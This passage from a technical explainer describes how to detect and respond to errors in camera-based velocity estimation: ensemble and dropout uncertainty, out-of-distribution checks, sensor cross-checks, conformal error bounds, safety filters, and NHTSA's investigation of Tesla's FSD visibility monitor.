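Frozen images are harder to handle because $r$ rises only briefly. When a camera repeats a frame, the object moving at 2 m/s is suddenly 67 mm from its predicted position, and the monitor raises an alarm. Within about a second, though, the filter's speed estimate settles at zero and $r$ returns to normal. If the alarm clears then, the controller will go on using an estimate of zero for a moving object. The alarm should stay on until a separate check shows that the images are live again. One check that needs little computation is whether consecutive frames are identical, pixel for pixel, since the noise in a live camera normally makes them differ.

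### Disagreement among several networks

Engineers can check a learned estimator by training several networks from different random starting values, running them all on the same frames, and treating a wide spread of estimates as a warning. Suppose five networks estimate a car's speed on a clear day as 4.8, 5.1, 5.0, 4.9 and 5.2 m/s, with a standard deviation of 0.16 m/s. If in fog they give 2.9, 4.4, 5.6, 3.5 and 6.1 m/s, the standard deviation rises to 1.35 m/s, and there is little reason to trust their average.

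The spread reveals only the errors that differ between networks. If each network's error is $b+\epsilon_i$, with $b$ common to all, then $b$ cancels out of every comparison. Networks trained on the same recordings tend to make similar errors in conditions the recordings lack. If the recordings contain no fog, all five networks might estimate about 3 m/s for a car travelling at 5 m/s in fog, and the spread would stay small despite the error.

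Running five networks also takes five times the computing. Dropout gives an approximate result with less computing. The software runs one network many times on the same input, randomly switching off different connections each time, and measures how much the output varies.

### The 2018 system that handed control back

In *Safe end-to-end imitation learning for model predictive control*, Lee, Saigol and Theodorou (2018) used dropout to decide when a camera-based controller should give up control. Their network learned by imitating a classical controller that planned ahead 40 to 60 times a second and always had access to the exact state. On a simulated cart-pole, the network received greyscale images and had to infer the speeds from them.

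It had two measures of uncertainty. Variation under dropout indicated what the network had not learned, usually because the training data did not cover it. A second output, $\sigma^2$, estimated the noise that more data would not remove. For a correct command $y$ and the network's command $\mu$, training minimised

$$\frac{(y-\mu)^2}{\sigma^2}+\log\sigma^2.$$

The first term penalizes low uncertainty when the error is large, and the second penalizes constantly high uncertainty. The best value of $\sigma^2$ is the typical squared error for that kind of input. Because $\sigma^2$ is learned from training examples, it may be far too small for an image unlike any of them.

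When the uncertainty passed a threshold, the classical controller took over. An earlier method, DropoutDAgger, used a threshold chosen by hand. Lee and colleagues instead searched for one. They drew random thresholds, ran the system with each, kept those that produced the highest reward, and drew the next set around them. The classical controller was better than the network, so rewarding success alone would have pushed the threshold to zero and left the classical controller in charge all the time. They therefore gave one point for each step under the network's control, plus a bonus for success equal to the length of the run.

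Suppose a run lasts 200 steps and a disturbance appears at step 100. Handing over to the classical controller at once earns 200 points from then on. Handing over 20 steps later earns 220 if the pole still stays up, but waiting so long that the pole falls earns at most 100. The reward so favours handing over at the last moment from which the classical controller can recover. That suits a machine whose backup is expensive to run, but leaves little margin if the real disturbance is worse than those in training.

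In the image tests, Lee and colleagues added an object that was absent from the training data. The uncertainty grew with the object's size. With colour images, the uncertainty was also extremely sensitive to the object's colour, so they switched to greyscale. In a second test, the network steered a simulated one-fifth-scale car at 5 m/s from camera images. An unfamiliar obstacle raised the uncertainty, and the classical controller took over in time to avoid it. But Lee and colleagues wrote that the uncertainty "increases far later than would be ideal", especially for fast tasks, and suggested predicting it ahead of time.

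The experiments show that a threshold on uncertainty can trigger a useful hand-back, but they are weak evidence about velocity. The network estimated the uncertainty in its command, not in a speed, and the disturbances were strange objects rather than false motion. The backup also received the exact state even when the images were corrupted, which few real machines can provide. A backup that depends on the same camera would be affected by the same corrupted images.

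### Detecting unfamiliar images

A monitor can also ask whether the images resemble the training data, without examining the controller's output. A common method has four steps:

1. Pass the training images through a network and record the features $z$ that it computes for each.
2. Calculate the average $m$ and covariance matrix $C$ of these features.
3. For each new image, calculate the distance $d^2=(z-m)^{\mathsf T}C^{-1}(z-m)$, which counts a deviation as large if the training images rarely varied in that direction.
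4. Raise an alarm if $d^2$ exceeds a limit set on ordinary images that were left out of the first two steps.

Checking for unfamiliar image features catches fog or a dirty lens if they change those features. It also raises alarms for harmless changes, such as new wallpaper, because an unfamiliar image does not always cause a wrong velocity estimate.

The reverse error, missing a real fault, matters more here. A monitor that checks images one at a time will pass a frozen frame or an unreported drop in frame rate, because each image is still normal. To detect such faults, the monitor has to test sequences, for example by applying the same distance measure to the differences between encoded frames. Even then, it will miss a false speed that falls within the usual range.

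### Cross-checks with another sensor

A second sensor can reveal a consistent error in the camera's estimate if it measures the same velocity and does not share the fault. Suppose the camera estimates a car's own speed with a typical error of 0.3 m/s and the wheel sensors with 0.1 m/s. If the errors are independent, the difference between the two estimates normally has a standard deviation of 0.32 m/s. If the software checks this difference 30 times a second, and the errors are also independent from one check to the next, the alarm limit must be about 1.4 m/s to keep false alarms to one an hour. A 10% scale error in the camera's estimate would exceed that limit at speeds above about 14 m/s. At walking pace, the software would miss the error unless it averaged the difference over a longer time.

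An IMU measures acceleration, so it can be used to check the camera's estimate of changes in speed. If the camera overstates every speed by 10% and the car brakes from 15 to 10 m/s, the camera shows a drop of 5.5 m/s and the IMU shows 5 m/s. At constant speed there is no change to compare, so this check can't reveal the error. Engineers can therefore expose a scale error by having the machine accelerate or brake gently from time to time.

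To check another vehicle's speed, the monitor needs radar, lidar or a physical limit, such as how quickly a car can brake. MonoRace also used a physical model to check its accelerometers. It replaced implausible readings immediately, so monitoring and response were a single step.

### Conformal bounds on the error

The tests above can indicate that something is wrong, but a controller also needs to know how large the error might be. Conformal prediction calculates such a limit from past errors without assuming that they are Gaussian:

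1. Collect $n$ test runs in which another instrument records the true velocity.
2. Note the largest velocity error in each run.
3. Sort these errors, and take the one in position $k=\lceil(n+1)(1-\delta)\rceil$ from the smallest as the bound $q$.

The largest error in a new run will then be at most $q$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, provided the new run comes from the same conditions as the old ones. This is because, if nothing distinguishes the new run from the others, its error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. With 99 runs and $\delta=5\%$, the bound is the 95th smallest error. For $\delta=0.1\%$, the method needs at least 999 runs.

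Using whole runs is important because a bound that holds for 95% of individual frames would permit, on average, 1.5 violations a second at 30 frames a second, and these might all occur together at the worst moment.

The guarantee also holds only on average across conditions. If 4% of the runs take place in fog, the bound could fail in all of them and still hold in 96% of runs overall. Calibrating separately for fog fixes this, but only if engineers have enough foggy runs with known velocities. They also need new test runs for each new controller.

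A fixed error bound does not indicate when the estimate fails during a run. Engineers can make the bound vary with conditions by dividing each past error by the uncertainty the network output at the time, finding a bound on these ratios, and multiplying that bound by the current uncertainty. The result widens in difficult scenes, as long as the network's uncertainty rises when the real error does.

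### What the machine can do after an alarm

Slowing down is often the mildest response. A car that brakes at 7 m/s² needs 45 m to stop from 25 m/s but only 16 m from 15 m/s. Slower driving also reduces blur, which may improve the estimate. On a busy motorway, however, sudden slowing raises the risk of a collision from behind, so a false alarm creates a new danger.

A warning has to come early enough for a person to take over. Suppose a car is travelling at 30 m/s towards a stopped vehicle, and the driver needs two seconds to look up, understand the situation and brake. The car covers 60 m before the driver brakes and another 64 m while stopping, so the warning has to come at least 124 m before the obstacle. A warning half a second before impact would leave only 15 m. Frequent false alarms make the problem worse. With one false alarm an hour and one real failure every thousand hours, a driver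 would get about a thousand false alarms for every real one.

A safety filter intervenes without waiting for a person. It lets the policy's commands through while a safety condition holds and overrides them when the condition is about to fail. For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, let $g$ be the gap, $\hat w$ the estimated closing speed, $e$ the largest expected error in that speed, $a$ the available braking and $\tau$ the delay before the brakes act. The filter brakes fully unless

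$$g>\tau(\hat w+e)+\frac{(\hat w+e)^2}{2a}.$$

With $\hat w=10$ m/s, $a=6$ m/s² and $\tau=0.2$ s, a filter that ignores estimation error brakes at a gap of 10.3 m. Allowing for an error of 1.5 m/s increases the gap to 13.3 m, and allowing for 5 m/s, as might be necessary in fog, increases it to 21.8 m. More complex filters search for the safe command closest to the one the policy chose, so they can adjust the command slightly instead of braking fully.

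The protection depends on how accurate $e$ is. If the filter allows for 1.5 m/s but the true closing speed is 14 m/s, the car starts to respond 13.3 m from the obstacle and hits it at 8.4 m/s. The filter does nothing if the cameras have not detected the obstacle, because it has no gap to check.

*VISION-SLS* and the 2025 vehicle controller with a separate gain for each perception mode, both described earlier, are designed to allow for error. They still need a way to detect when the real errors no longer fit their assumptions.

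Some machines have no safe way to stop. An industrial robot arm can usually hold its position using the sensors in its joints, but a balanced pole falls as soon as the cart stops correcting it. A drone that switches off its motors at 10 m hits the ground at 14 m/s. It can't reliably hover either, because it needs a velocity estimate to stay in place. If it descends from 10 m at 1 m/s without its camera, and its tilt estimate is off by half a degree, it will be drifting sideways at almost 0.9 m/s when it lands. Descending twice as fast halves the drift but doubles the vertical speed at impact. Ingenuity faced this problem on flight 72, when its software ran out of ground features to track during the descent. Designers of such machines have to choose the emergency manoeuvre in advance and make sure it works with the remaining sensors.

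### The investigation of Tesla's visibility monitor

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers, accelerates and brakes under the driver's supervision, and relies only on cameras to detect the road and other road users. When Tesla began removing radar in mid-2021, it introduced a degradation detection system, which is meant to detect poor camera visibility and warn the driver. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, is investigating whether that system works.

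NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, on 17 October 2024 after four reported crashes, covering about 2.4 million vehicles. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) describes the alleged problem broadly, as a failure to react appropriately to reduced visibility. On 18 March 2026, the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, covering an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. It now describes the alleged problem more specifically, as the monitor's failure to detect degraded visibility and warn the driver appropriately.

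The case is based on nine crashes, in which one person died and another was injured. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), NHTSA's summary of the first stage, reports that FSD did not detect common conditions such as glare and airborne dust, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar surroundings, and in each one FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

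Those two failures need different monitors. A vehicle that was 40 m ahead a moment ago cannot have vanished, so a lost track can trigger an alarm. If the system never detected the vehicle, it has no prediction to compare with a measurement, and only another sensor or a visibility check could give a warning.

Tesla started developing an update to the monitor on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023. Tesla's own analysis concluded that the update, had it been installed, might have affected three of the nine crashes, which does not mean it would have prevented them. In its second summary from March 2026, which opened the engineering analysis, NHTSA wrote that it did not yet know when Tesla had deployed the update or which vehicles had it. The agency also extended its concerns to the updated monitor and listed six more incidents for review.

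An investigation does not mean that the agency has found a defect, and no public evidence shows that wrong velocity estimates caused these crashes. A system that never detects a vehicle has no velocity estimate for it, which is a different failure from misjudging its speed. Nobody can calculate a failure rate from nine crashes without knowing how far the cars drove in poor visibility. The count may also be too low. Tesla told the agency that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly.

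In its later *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), sent on 2 July, NHTSA asks Tesla how accurately its sensors measure relative velocity in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. It also asks how long the system takes to recognise an obscurity after it first comes into view, and how long it then takes to alert the driver and to disengage. Engineers could use those intervals to work out how much time a driver has.

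NHTSA also asks about the trade-off between false alarms and missed failures. It requests the thresholds and error counts for two versions of the monitor, and asks whether changes meant to reduce unnecessary braking made it miss more real hazards. It also asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. A less prominent alert may make false alarms less annoying, but drivers may also take longer to notice a real failure.

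NHTSA also requested all material related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras in conditions like those of the nine crashes. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* suggests that the document shows radar detecting hazards that cameras miss. However, Electrek says it does not know what the document contains, and the title alone is not evidence of how well either sensor performs.

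Tesla's answers to NHTSA's 24 questions were originally due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline for eight of them to 23 September, including those on "Radar Saves Us", the individual crashes and unnecessary braking. The answer on relative velocity was still due in August. Neither Tesla nor the agency appears to have published the answers. In October, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) still treated the investigation as open. The investigation's status in December 2026 is unconfirmed.

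Even a timely alert helps only if the driver is attentive. Digital Trends reports that, according to Tesla's manual, the camera that watches the driver's eyes cannot monitor them in poor light or when sunglasses or a hat hide them. Tesla has since changed this monitoring in FSD version 15, which it began releasing to a first group of users on 21 November 2026. The release notes reproduced in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026) list better monitoring of drivers who wear hats or sunglasses, less strict monitoring in the faster driving profiles, and improved speed handling in bad weather. They give no measurements of velocity error or warning time in fog or glare. The nine crashes involved older software, so they do not directly test this version.
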